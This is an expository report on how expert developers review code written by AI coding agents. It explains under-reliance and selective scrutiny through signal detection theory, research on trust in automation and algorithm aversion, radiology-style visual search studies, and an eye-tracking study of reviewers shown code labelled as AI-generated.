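# Under-Reliance and Selective Scrutiny in Expert Review of AI-Written Code

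## Reviewing AI-written code, and what under-reliance means

Code review is a quality check in which someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it takes effect. Most teams organise reviews around the pull request, a proposal to merge a change into a shared body of code. The reviewer sees the new lines beside the old ones (a view called a diff), a short description of the change and usually the results of automated tests. Reviewers look for faults, keep the code readable for future maintainers and learn how unfamiliar parts of the system work.

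On GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source software, a reviewer ends a review with one of three decisions, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. The reviewer can comment, which leaves feedback without approving the change or requesting changes; approve, which signals that the change is ready to merge; or request changes, which names what the author should address before merging. Reviewers can also attach remarks to single lines and suggest exact replacements. Project administrators can require approval before merging. If a pull request changes substantially after a reviewer has approved it, the reviewer can dismiss the approval, and the pull request then needs a new review, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*.

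### When an AI agent wrote the change

AI coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are programs that use large language models to read and edit a project's files, run tests and open pull requests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an estimate that between 22% and 29% of more than 120,000 code repositories had adopted such agents by February 2026. It also cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. This report is about the people who do review agents' code.

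Reviewers of human-written code judge it partly by its author. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, describes the usual cues: the author's track record, knowledge of that part of the system, and readiness to answer questions. When a line looks odd, the reviewer asks about it, and a reply such as "the billing service times out after ten seconds" can settle the matter in a minute.

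When an agent writes code, there may be nobody who had a reason for writing it that way. "With AI-generated code there's no author intent to appeal to", one respondent wrote. Rahman and colleagues call the person who prompted the agent a partial substitute for an author, because that person can accept responsibility for the change without being able to explain it. A reviewer can ask the agent for an explanation, but the explanation is also generated and needs checking. Tests have the same problem, because an agent that has misunderstood what a function should do may write a test based on the same misunderstanding, and the test will pass.

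Reading unfamiliar code was already hard before AI tools. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, list difficulties that earlier researchers reported: code is harder to understand for someone who did not write it, AI-generated code can contain bugs that are hidden or unlike those people make, and developers tend to avoid reading closely when they want to finish a task. The paper is a plan for an interview study and has no results yet, but it reflects that researchers in this area worry mostly about people who accept too much AI-generated code.

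Reviewers often cannot tell which code a person wrote and which an AI wrote. A person may prompt an agent, rewrite half of the result and submit the whole under their own name. Reviewers infer authorship from the description, the style and the contributor's habits, unless the code has a provenance label, which marks it as written by a person or an AI. In an experiment, the researcher may assign that label, and it may be false.

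### Four outcomes of a review

If a change is either sound or faulty, and the reviewer either accepts it or objects, there are four possible results.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects or queries |
|---|---|---|
| **Code is sound** | Correct acceptance | False alarm (under-reliance) |
| **Code is faulty** | Miss (over-reliance) | Hit |

Over-reliance means accepting faulty AI output, while under-reliance means rejecting, redoing or over-checking sound output. Rahman and colleagues describe the contrast in terms of evidence, noting that a reviewer may approve plausible code without adequate scrutiny or reject a useful contribution despite sufficient evidence for it.

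The two terms in the table describe the results of a review, not the reviewer's attitude. A reviewer who says they never trust AI code still over-relies on it whenever they miss a fault.

An invented example shows how. Suppose an agent submits 100 pull requests and 20 are faulty, of which 12 contain a logic error and 8 conflict with another part of the system. A relaxed reviewer flags 8 of the 12 logic errors, 4 of the 8 conflicts and 4 of the 80 correct pull requests. A suspicious reviewer, convinced that AI gets logic wrong, checks every calculation and flags 11 of the 12 logic errors. That leaves little time for the rest of the system, so this reviewer catches only 1 of the 8 conflicts, and also flags 16 of the 80 correct pull requests. Both reviewers catch 12 faulty pull requests and miss 8, but the suspicious one raises four times as many false alarms and has probably worked longer.

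Real reviews are harder to classify using the table. A pull request may run to hundreds of lines, and a reviewer can object to a sound function in one file while missing a fault in another. The request for changes then looks like a hit, even though the fault remains. To score reviews accurately, researchers put known errors, called seeded faults, into the code and record which ones each reviewer finds. The table also leaves out a form of under-reliance that the verdict doesn't show, in which a reviewer spends an hour rebuilding a sound change from scratch before approving it.

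A rejection in an open-source project doesn't prove that the code was bad or that the reviewer judged it unfairly. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an analysis by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear failures by the agent. Not all the others are cases of under-reliance, because projects also reject good changes when another pull request has already solved the problem.

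### The kinds of error a reviewer might look for

"Faulty" covers a good many things, and a reviewer who is alert to one may be blind to another. Six kinds cover most of what reviewers complain about:

- Logic: a loop that adds up an invoice stops one item early.
- Security: a search box passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so that a visitor can read other people's records.
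- Integration with the rest of the system: a new function returns local time where every other part of the program expects universal time.
- Missing parts: a form gains a field for a phone number, but nothing saves the number.
- Needless complexity or duplication: the change adds a new routine for reading dates although the project already has one.
- Style: variable names follow a different convention from the rest of the project.

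These problems differ in where a reviewer can find the evidence. Reading the changed lines reveals many logic errors and nearly all lapses of style. To notice duplication or poor integration, a reviewer has to know or look up code outside the diff. One practitioner whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed complained that duplication makes AI code "harder to review from within the small context of just files changed". A missing part is hard to notice because there is no line to look at. Spending more effort on the diff will not help much with duplication, poor integration or missing parts.

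Developers' expectations about AI mistakes may also be out of date. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers sorted 333 bugs in AI-generated Python code into ten patterns, including misreadings of the request, syntax errors, and code biased by the wording of the prompt. The bugs came from versions of tools such as Codex and CodeGen that are now several generations old. Developers who learned what to expect from AI code in those years may still be looking for the same mistakes.

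### How often the code is wrong

Whether distrust is misplaced depends on how often the system is wrong. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches how often it is right, task by task. A well-calibrated reviewer checks more carefully on tasks where the agent is less reliable. An extra check is therefore good practice on a risky change but wasteful on a routine one.

By late 2026 coding models are very capable. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in a human expert's working time. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page explaining the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. That November Kinniment, Shetty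 and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

METR's tasks are tidier than much of the work that reaches a reviewer. METR describes them as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a computer can score. It also reports that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially under holistic scoring. A long time horizon is therefore better evidence that an agent can get the logic right than that its code will fit a particular project.

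Performance also varies widely between kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own use of coding agents, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports the figures. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. A reviewer's trust can therefore be about right on average but wrong for most kinds of task. If a reviewer at such a company assumed that all agent work was right about half the time, that estimate would be close for the research tasks, far too low for the training-run checks and far too high for the inference code.

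Takerngsaksiri and colleagues give a rough error rate for merged code. They followed pull requests from 2025 in popular open-source projects and counted those that needed a verified fix within 30 days. The share was 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Reviewers therefore had a basis for being somewhat more suspicious of agent code that year, though the great majority of merged changes from either source needed no such fix. The count leaves out faults that nobody noticed within a month and those that reviewers caught before the merge, and the agents of 2025 were weaker than today's.

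The error rate matters because false alarms come from sound code, and a better agent produces more of it. If the suspicious reviewer from the invented example kept the same habits while the number of faulty changes fell from 20 in 100 to 5, the reviewer would object to 19 sound changes and catch 3 faulty ones, compared with 16 and 12 before. The reviewer would be no worse than before, but would still have habits suited to the earlier, more error-prone agent.

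### The claim in five links

The claim is that distrust leads skilled developers to check AI-written code harder but more narrowly, so that they miss some kinds of error while objecting to sound code. It has five links:

1. Experts trust code less when they believe an AI wrote it. (Of the practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 64.9% gave AI-authored pull requests a lower initial trust rating than human ones.)
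2. Distrust makes them put more effort into the review.
3. The extra effort goes to the errors they expect from an AI, at the expense of other kinds. This is selective scrutiny.
4. Errors of those other kinds slip through.
5. Reviewers flag sound code as faulty.

Some of these could be true while others are false. If distrustful reviewers spread their extra effort evenly over all kinds of error, distrust would make reviews slower but better, and there would be little to worry about beyond the extra time. If false alarms rose but misses did not, the more likely explanation would be that reviewers need less suspicion before they object (a lower criterion, in signal detection theory), which need not involve any change in attention. Misses and false alarms also have causes unrelated to distrust, such as fatigue or a very large code change. To attribute them to distrust, a researcher has to show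 reviewers the same code under different provenance labels, or vary trust in some other way while keeping the code the same.

No study found so far tests the whole chain; each covers one or two links. The survey by Rahman and colleagues covers trust and effort, but only through self-reports. They discuss their work alongside three experiments that varied what people were told about who wrote the code. Huang and colleagues recorded where 37 students looked and which pull requests they accepted. Tang and colleagues observed how 28 students checked and repaired code, which is evidence about effort. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject correct and incorrect revisions, so their data measure misses and false alarms but not where anyone looked. Two of the three experiments used students, whereas the claim is about experts.

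## How distrust could make a review both stricter and narrower

A distrustful reviewer may object on weaker evidence than a trusting one, or may look for different things. Either change would alter the number of hits and false alarms, so researchers cannot tell which happened from a tally of verdicts alone. Signal detection theory gives them a way to separate the two.

### Sensitivity and criterion

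A reviewer has to judge whether a change is faulty from how suspicious it looks, which is an unreliable sign. A sound change can look odd because it uses an unfamiliar technique, and a faulty one can look tidy. If many changes were plotted by how suspicious they looked, the sound ones and the faulty ones would form two overlapping bell curves, with the faulty ones more suspicious on average. The reviewer objects when a change looks suspicious enough to pass a certain threshold.

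That point is the criterion. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of faulty changes that the reviewer flags, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound changes flagged. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer with a d' of 0 cannot tell faulty code from sound code. c is 0 when the criterion lies midway between the peaks, positive when the reviewer is reluctant to object, and negative when the reviewer objects readily. Some papers leave out the minus sign, which reverses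 the sign of c, so anyone comparing studies needs to check which version each one uses.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses an example to show why percentages alone mislead. Two people study 25 faces and then try to pick them out from 25 new ones. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The second says yes to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new. Their memory for the faces is about equally good, with a d' of about 2 for both, but the second person says yes more readily. The second is therefore right 74% of the time, compared with 84% for the first.

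### A worked example

Suppose reviewers see 200 changes, of which 20 have logic faults, 20 have other faults (such as missing parts or poor integration) and 160 are sound. A neutral reviewer catches 60% of both kinds of fault and flags 10% of the sound changes, which gives 24 hits and 16 false alarms. Since z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, d' is 1.53 and c is 0.51.

Distrust could change this reviewer in at least three ways:

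| Reviewer | Logic faults caught (of 20) | Other faults caught (of 20) | Sound changes flagged (of 160) | Overall d' | Overall c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12 | 12 | 16 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Sceptic who only lowers the criterion | 15 | 15 | 32 | 1.53 | 0.07 |
| Sceptic who also narrows the search | 16 | 8 | 32 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Sceptic who checks everything better | 16 | 16 | 16 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

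The sceptic who only lowers the criterion for objecting tells faulty code from sound code no better than the neutral reviewer does. This sceptic flags 20% of the sound changes and catches about 76% of both logic faults and other faults. The narrow sceptic also flags 20% of the sound changes, but catches 80% of the logic faults and only 40% of the others.

The narrow sceptic has 24 hits, the same as the neutral reviewer. Anyone who looked only at the overall hit rate would see 60% for both and conclude that distrust had no effect on detection. Including false alarms would help a little, because overall d' falls from 1.53 to 1.09, but that drop would suggest that the reviewer had become worse at detecting every kind of fault. When d' is calculated separately for each kind, with the same 20% false-alarm rate, it is 1.68 for logic faults and 0.59 for the rest, so the reviewer has become slightly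 better at detecting logic faults and much worse at detecting the others.

The faults that researchers choose to seed can therefore determine the result. Distrust would look useful in an experiment that seeded only logic errors, because the narrow sceptic would catch more of them than the neutral reviewer, but harmful in one where the only faults were missing parts. To test for selective scrutiny, a study has to include both errors that reviewers expect from an AI and errors that they do not expect, and score the two kinds separately.

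It also helps to record what the reviewer objected to. Suppose the neutral reviewer's 16 false alarms divide evenly between supposed logic faults and other supposed faults, and each kind has its own false-alarm rate. The neutral reviewer's d' is then 1.90 for both kinds. If 28 of the narrow sceptic's 32 false alarms allege a logic fault, the sceptic's d' is 1.78 for logic faults and 1.71 for the rest. The sceptic can then recognise both kinds nearly as well as the neutral reviewer, but suspects logic faults more readily and other faults less readily. If the 32 false alarms divide evenly, d' is 2.12 for logic faults and 1.03 for the rest, and the sceptic has lost much of the ability to notice other faults, presumably from not looking for them.

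The difference affects which remedy will work. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory quality-control inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in criterion, which remedies for falling sensitivity would not fix. A reviewer who needs too much evidence before suspecting a missing part may only need to be told that agents often leave parts out. A reviewer who never looked for missing parts needs time, or a tool that shows what is outside the diff.

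The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide, which may not be true in code review. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no verdicts cannot show whether it is, but researchers can check by asking reviewers to rate how sure they are. Small samples also cause problems. A reviewer who catches all three seeded faults has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults, giving 3.5 out of 4, or 88%. With so few faults, the correction can affect the score as much as the reviewer's skill does.

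### When faults become rare

The narrow sceptic, like the suspicious reviewer described earlier, wastes more effort as agents improve. If only 5% of the 200 changes are faulty, split evenly between the two kinds, the same habits produce 6 hits and 38 false alarms. The share of objections that are right falls from three in seven to about one in seven.

Even the sceptic who only lowers the criterion ends up with a worse trade-off between false alarms and faults caught. With 20% of changes faulty, this reviewer raised 16 more false alarms than the neutral one and caught about 6 more faults, or roughly 2.6 extra false alarms for each extra fault. With 5% faulty, the ratio is about 12. The extra suspicion may still be worthwhile. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes, then even at the 5% rate the suspicion saves time whenever a missed fault would waste more than two hours. A security hole can waste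 far more than that, but a badly named variable would not justify the extra false alarms.

Warning devices have the same problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains that most warnings from a car's collision alarm can be false, even when the alarm is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate, because collisions are so rare.

The arithmetic assumes that reviewers keep their habits as faults become rarer, but people who search images change theirs when targets become rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons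 from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion rose greatly (a standardised difference of 1.80), while their sensitivity hardly changed. The shift was not reliably smaller among professional radiologists and baggage screeners than among novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results.

If code reviewers behave the same way, they would gradually become less suspicious as agents improved, and the main danger would shift from false alarms to misses. The size of the change is hard to guess because most of the experiments compared sets in which about half the images contained targets with sets in which 2% to 5% did, a much bigger drop than from 20% to 5%.

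The shift in criterion was also larger when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right. Reviewers seldom get such feedback, since a missed fault may surface weeks later or never. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time without feedback, the opposite happens, and people count more borderline items as members of a category as it becomes rarer. A reviewer who did this would start to treat small oddities as faults once real faults had become scarce. Caruso and colleagues note that this widening has not appeared reliably in search tasks, so it is only a possibility for code review.

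### Trust, misuse and disuse

The worked example assumes that distrust changes how people check. Most of the theory behind that assumption comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation (over-relying on it) from disuse (neglecting or underusing it). Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI code are versions of these two failures.

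According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often happen because designers did not consider how rare the danger was. Something similar could happen in code review. A developer who receives seven objections from a sceptical reviewer and finds six of them groundless may begin to dismiss all seven. False alarms could therefore lead to missed defects later, although Parasuraman and Riley were writing about warnings from machines, not from people.

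Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own ability also affect what people do. Distrust therefore doesn't always make reviewers put in more effort. A developer with thirty pull requests waiting may distrust every one of them and still skim, so a survey that shows low trust in AI code is not evidence that reviewers check it closely.

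Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two aspects of how well trust fits a system, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes with capability. Someone who trusts an excellent agent only slightly more than a poor one has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions or moments. The agents at OpenAI that passed most checks on training runs but failed most complex inference tasks need a reviewer with high specificity, who would examine inference code more closely.

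By this standard, selective checking can be a sign of well-placed trust. If an agent makes most of its mistakes in logic, a reviewer with limited time should spend more of it on logic. The narrow sceptic in the example goes wrong because the agent makes as many mistakes of other kinds. Whether selective scrutiny does harm depends on how well reviewers' expectations match the errors that current agents make, and those expectations vary among reviewers.

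Wary people can miss more automation failures than complacent ones. In a study described in Lee and See's review, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation, then had them monitor a system that sometimes failed. When the system's reliability was constant, the more complacent people detected 53.4% of the failures and the less complacent ones 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to a machine's performance. However, the scale measured a general disposition, and a developer who is relaxed about technology can still distrust a particular coding agent.

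The evidence on expertise is mixed as well. Lee and See cite a study by Riley in which pilots, who use automation every day, trusted and relied on it more than students did. In a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people with expertise in a subject relied less on a formula's forecasts and did worse as a result. Senior developers resemble both groups, since they know the subject and many now use AI tools daily. The theory does not settle whether experts should trust AI code less than novices do.

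### Losing confidence after seeing errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) investigated why people reject a statistical model that forecasts better than they do. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used real data on past applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict how well each one had done. A statistical model made its predictions from the same data.

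One group first saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants beside the true results. A second group made their own forecasts and then saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their cash bonus for ten more applicants.

Participants who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts did not fall significantly after they saw themselves make larger mistakes than the model. The pattern also held when participants ranked American states by airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In three of four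 studies, it held even among participants who had seen the model beat the human.

These experiments suggest how the first link in the claim, lower trust in AI code, might arise. Reviewing consists largely of looking for errors, so reviewers regularly notice an agent's mistakes, while its successes attract little attention. If they forgive a colleague's slip more easily than an agent's, they could trust the agent less than it deserves, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the colleague.

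Dietvorst and colleagues also noticed that people bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecast than when it was their own, though this comparison is between separate experiments. They suggest that aversion to algorithms may be stronger among people whose work the algorithm could replace. Developers who review the kind of code they used to write would be in that group.

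The participants were mostly students and online workers, and each made one choice between two forecasters. None had to inspect a forecast for mistakes and decide whether to send it back. The studies measured confidence and choice, so they provide no evidence that distrust leads to closer or narrower checking.

Aversion does not appear everywhere, either. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They also point out that researchers often cite Dietvorst and colleagues on the use of algorithms in general, although that paper concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err. Two meta-analyses show how much depends on the setting. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI (a standardised difference of 0.21). The other,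 described in MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need for a personal approach.

Most code has little need for a personal approach, so reviewers' trust should depend mainly on how capable they think the agent is. If so, their distrust of AI code should fade as they notice agents improving.

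### Why a search might narrow

Selective scrutiny, the third link, has no direct counterpart in the research on trust. The closest evidence comes from experiments on visual search, many of them inspired by radiology. Radiologists and code reviewers both search complex material for faults that are usually absent, and can keep looking until they decide to move on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this kind of search with older experiments on vigilance, in which people watched for signals that appeared only briefly.

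After finding one abnormality, people sometimes miss a second, an error radiologists call satisfaction of search. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 50 years of work on it. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested it by hiding faint faces, some easy to spot and others hard, in photographs of forests. Sixty people without medical training found 58% of the hard faces when these appeared alone, but 48% when the same picture also contained an easy one. Eighteen radiologists found 69% and 50%, though Hollingworth and colleagues consider that sample too small to rely on by itself.

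This was partly because people stopped searching early. When untrained participants missed the hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if they found nothing, and 12.8 seconds if they found the easy face. Code reviewers may be similarly tempted to stop early, since one serious fault is enough to justify requesting changes. But they usually get a second look when the author sends the pull request back, which a radiologist may not.

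Reviewers who stopped early would miss errors of any kind in the code they had not yet reached. The perceptual-set hypothesis, another explanation of satisfaction of search, fits selective scrutiny better. According to this hypothesis, finding one abnormality biases the search towards similar ones and makes the searcher less sensitive to those that look different. A reviewer who finds an off-by-one error in an agent's first function might then read the rest of the change for off-by-one errors. Hollingworth and colleagues report that the review by Adamo and colleagues found substantial support for this hypothesis and for the idea that dealing with the first find uses up mental resources needed for the second.

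People can also narrow their search before they have found anything. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports, from earlier experiments and its own, that when two kinds of target occur in the same task at different rates, searchers miss the rarer kind more often. Tiredness or general inattention should affect both kinds, so it cannot easily explain the gap. These searchers are the nearest laboratory equivalent of the narrow sceptic, but they learned the rates from the task itself, while a developer may bring expectations formed on an older generation of agents. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* raises the possibility that mismatches between expected and true rates themselves cause search errors, and notes that expectations from experience and from instructions affect search differently.

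Radiologists also face incidental findings, which *How did I miss that?* distinguishes from satisfaction of search. In satisfaction of search, the second target is typically the same type as the first, such as another fracture, whereas an incidental finding is typically a different type from what the radiologist is looking for. For example, a radiologist checking an image for pneumonia might miss a cancer. A reviewer who examines an agent's arithmetic and overlooks a missing permission check makes much the same mistake.

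In the best-known demonstration of this kind of blindness, Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in a series of scans. In the last case, they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 did not report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. If the same can happen in code review, a record of where reviewers looked does not prove that they noticed what was there.

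The gorilla experiment is weaker evidence about expertise than its fame suggests. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that four of the radiologists saw the gorilla and none of the novices did. It also notes that skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in a well-known film of a ball game. Expertise often reduces this kind of blindness, although the same paper argues that expertise can also increase it. The gorilla is also not a medical finding, so missing it would not harm a patient. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found only five papers that tested for inattentional blindness in radiology, some of which used clinically relevant objects such as a breast mass.

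These findings need care when applied to code. A searcher can recognise a nodule or a face at a particular place within seconds, but a reviewer may find a logic error only after following a value through several functions, and a missing part doesn't appear in the diff. Reviewers can also run the program or question the author. The visual search studies make narrowing plausible because they show that expectations shape what trained people notice, but they don't measure how much code reviewers narrow their search or show whether distrust is the cause.

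### The case that distrust improves review

Distrust might simply make people review better, as many practitioners believe it does for them. The last row of the table shows this case, in which reviewers catch more faults of both kinds without raising more false alarms. Such a reviewer reads every line, runs the code, searches the project for duplicates and checks what the change left out.

Some of the search experiments suggest that distrust could make a review stricter. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the effect shrank when searchers had more intrinsic motivation, and distrust could motivate a reviewer in a similar way. In the forest experiment, people kept searching for between 2.4 and 21.2 seconds after finding an easy face, and those who searched longer found more of the hard ones (a correlation of 0.54). A developer who thinks "if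 it got that wrong, what else did it get wrong?" would keep reading after the first fault, so distrust would counteract satisfaction of search.

Other attempts to make searchers more careful, such as slowing them down or changing what they expect, have not reliably made them more thorough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only one raised detection, by inserting short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, and it also raised false alarms. In *Great expectations*, small differences in the instructions gave one group low expectations and another high ones, but the two groups were about equally likely to find both targets when an image contained two (56% and 53%).

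Narrowing is easiest to explain when the reviewer's time is fixed, because ten extra minutes on the logic leave ten fewer for everything else. A reviewer with no time limit may add those minutes without giving anything up, and would narrow the search only if expecting logic errors made other faults harder to notice. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving reviewers the same code under different provenance labels, with a deadline for some and none for others. If an AI label reduced the detection of unexpected faults only under the deadline, the cause would be a shortage of time. If it did so without a deadline too, the reviewers' expectations would be the more likely cause, and longer reviews would not be enough to correct the narrowing.

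## Eye-tracking studies of where reviewers look

An eye tracker records where on a screen someone is looking, often 60 or more times a second. Researchers use it to test the second and third links of the claim, that reviewers work harder on code they think an AI wrote and that their attention shifts to particular parts of it. Unlike a survey, an eye tracker doesn't depend on reviewers' accounts of how carefully they read.

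### Fixations and saccades

When people read, their eyes rest on one spot for roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds, then jump to another. Researchers call the rests fixations and the jumps saccades. People take in most information during fixations. To compare parts of a screen, researchers mark out areas of interest, such as a function, a bug report or a test file, and add up the fixation time in each.

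Total fixation time is a fairly direct measure of how long a reviewer spent on a piece of code, but it doesn't show why. The reviewer may have found the code suspicious, difficult or interesting. Saccades are harder to interpret, and two papers interpret short ones differently. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, treat short saccades as a sign of detailed reading and long ones as a sign of skimming. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, expected short saccades from people who distrust the code, on the theory that distrust makes their search more random and less efficient.

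Expertise also makes gaze data harder to interpret. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) reports that some studies found experts make longer saccades and shorter fixations than novices, while others found experts make more fixations. Experts consistently read code less linearly, though, moving around it to follow the program's logic and test their guesses. An expert's long saccade may be a jump to the function that the current line calls. For this reason, researchers often combine gaze data with interviews or performance scores.

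### More time on code labelled as AI-generated

Most participants in this research have been students, but Khojah and colleagues recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations in two European countries. The practitioners had worked in the industry for an average of seven years. Twenty were software developers or engineers, and the others included testers, data scientists and a security engineer.

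Each participant reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers adapted the files from two popular open-source projects, Requests and Home Assistant, using versions from before October 2021 to ensure that people had written all the code. In two of the four files, a highlighted comment said that a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI had generated one or two segments. The comment also gave a date and the supposed prompt. There were seven such segments, from 2 to 25 lines long. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a segment with a label and others saw it without one.

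Participants looked at code for longer when it had the label. The estimated effect was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 0.09 to 0.56). Taken alone, that corresponds to about 39% more time (9% to 75%), but the effect differed between segments. With the label, participants looked at a 25-line segment for about 15 seconds longer, an increase of 60%. They looked at six lines with nested conditions for about 5 seconds longer, compared with 15 seconds without the label. The label made little difference for very short or simple code.

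A game developer in the study suggested why complexity matters. If a person had written strangely complex code, this developer would assume they had a reason for it, but the same code from an AI would just look strange. Reviewers who cannot assume a reason have to work out for themselves whether the complexity is necessary.

Saccade length did not change (estimate 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). Saccades typically covered 85 to 110 pixels whether or not the code had a label. Khojah and colleagues conclude that the label made reviews longer but no more thorough.

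That conclusion relies heavily on one measure. Reading a function twice in the same way doubles fixation time but leaves average saccade length unchanged, and most people would call two readings more thorough than one. The saccade data show only that participants did not read in finer steps. They also leave out much of what a careful reviewer does. Because the researchers compared saccades within each segment, looking at another part of the file to check how it uses the function would hardly affect the results.

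It is also unclear how much of the extra time came from distrust. The label highlighted the code, which may attract attention whatever the comment says, and gave reviewers a prompt to compare with the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their reviews. Five treated it as a requirement that the code had to meet, seven as documentation, and two as both. Those who treated it as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, which takes time even for a reviewer who trusts the tool. An experiment could separate these causes by highlighting human-written code in the same way and replacing the prompt with a colleague's description of the task.

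Most participants expressed some mistrust of language models, but those who trusted them did not necessarily spend less time on the labelled code.

### What reviewers said they were looking for

The post-review interviews are more relevant to the claim about narrow checking. Twelve of the 32 participants said they had looked for different things in the labelled code. Those with less trust in AI focused on logical errors, often because earlier tools had misunderstood their prompts. Those with more trust expected the logic to be sound and paid more attention to readability, conventions and consistency with the rest of the project.

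One developer with two years' experience thought that tests and automated style checks would catch most human mistakes, but that AI code might pass them and "still be logically wrong". A test manager with six years' experience expected more logical errors from people and more quality problems from AI. The two would probably look for different faults in the same AI-written function.

The less trusting participants resemble the narrow sceptic in the earlier worked example, but the more trusting ones were selective too. If these accounts are right, selective scrutiny comes from having a definite idea of how AI fails, and distrust mainly affects which faults a reviewer looks for. The other 20 participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code, so most reviewers did not report narrowing their search.

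Khojah and colleagues found no consistent gaze pattern that distinguished the 12 from the rest. The individual gaze paths they describe suggest that expectations affect which segments people return to, but each comparison is between a labelled file and a different, unlabelled one, so the code itself may explain the difference. A change in reviewers' criteria also might not appear in gaze data, because the eye tracker records the same fixation whether a reviewer is checking a line's logic or judging its variable names.

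### Reported and observed thoroughness

Participants' descriptions of their own reviewing did not match the recordings well. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings showed only that they had looked at it for longer. Some who said that the label had made no difference still gave the labelled segments extra attention. The test manager said they gave labelled code little attention when they had no time to spare, yet they spent more time on the labelled segments.

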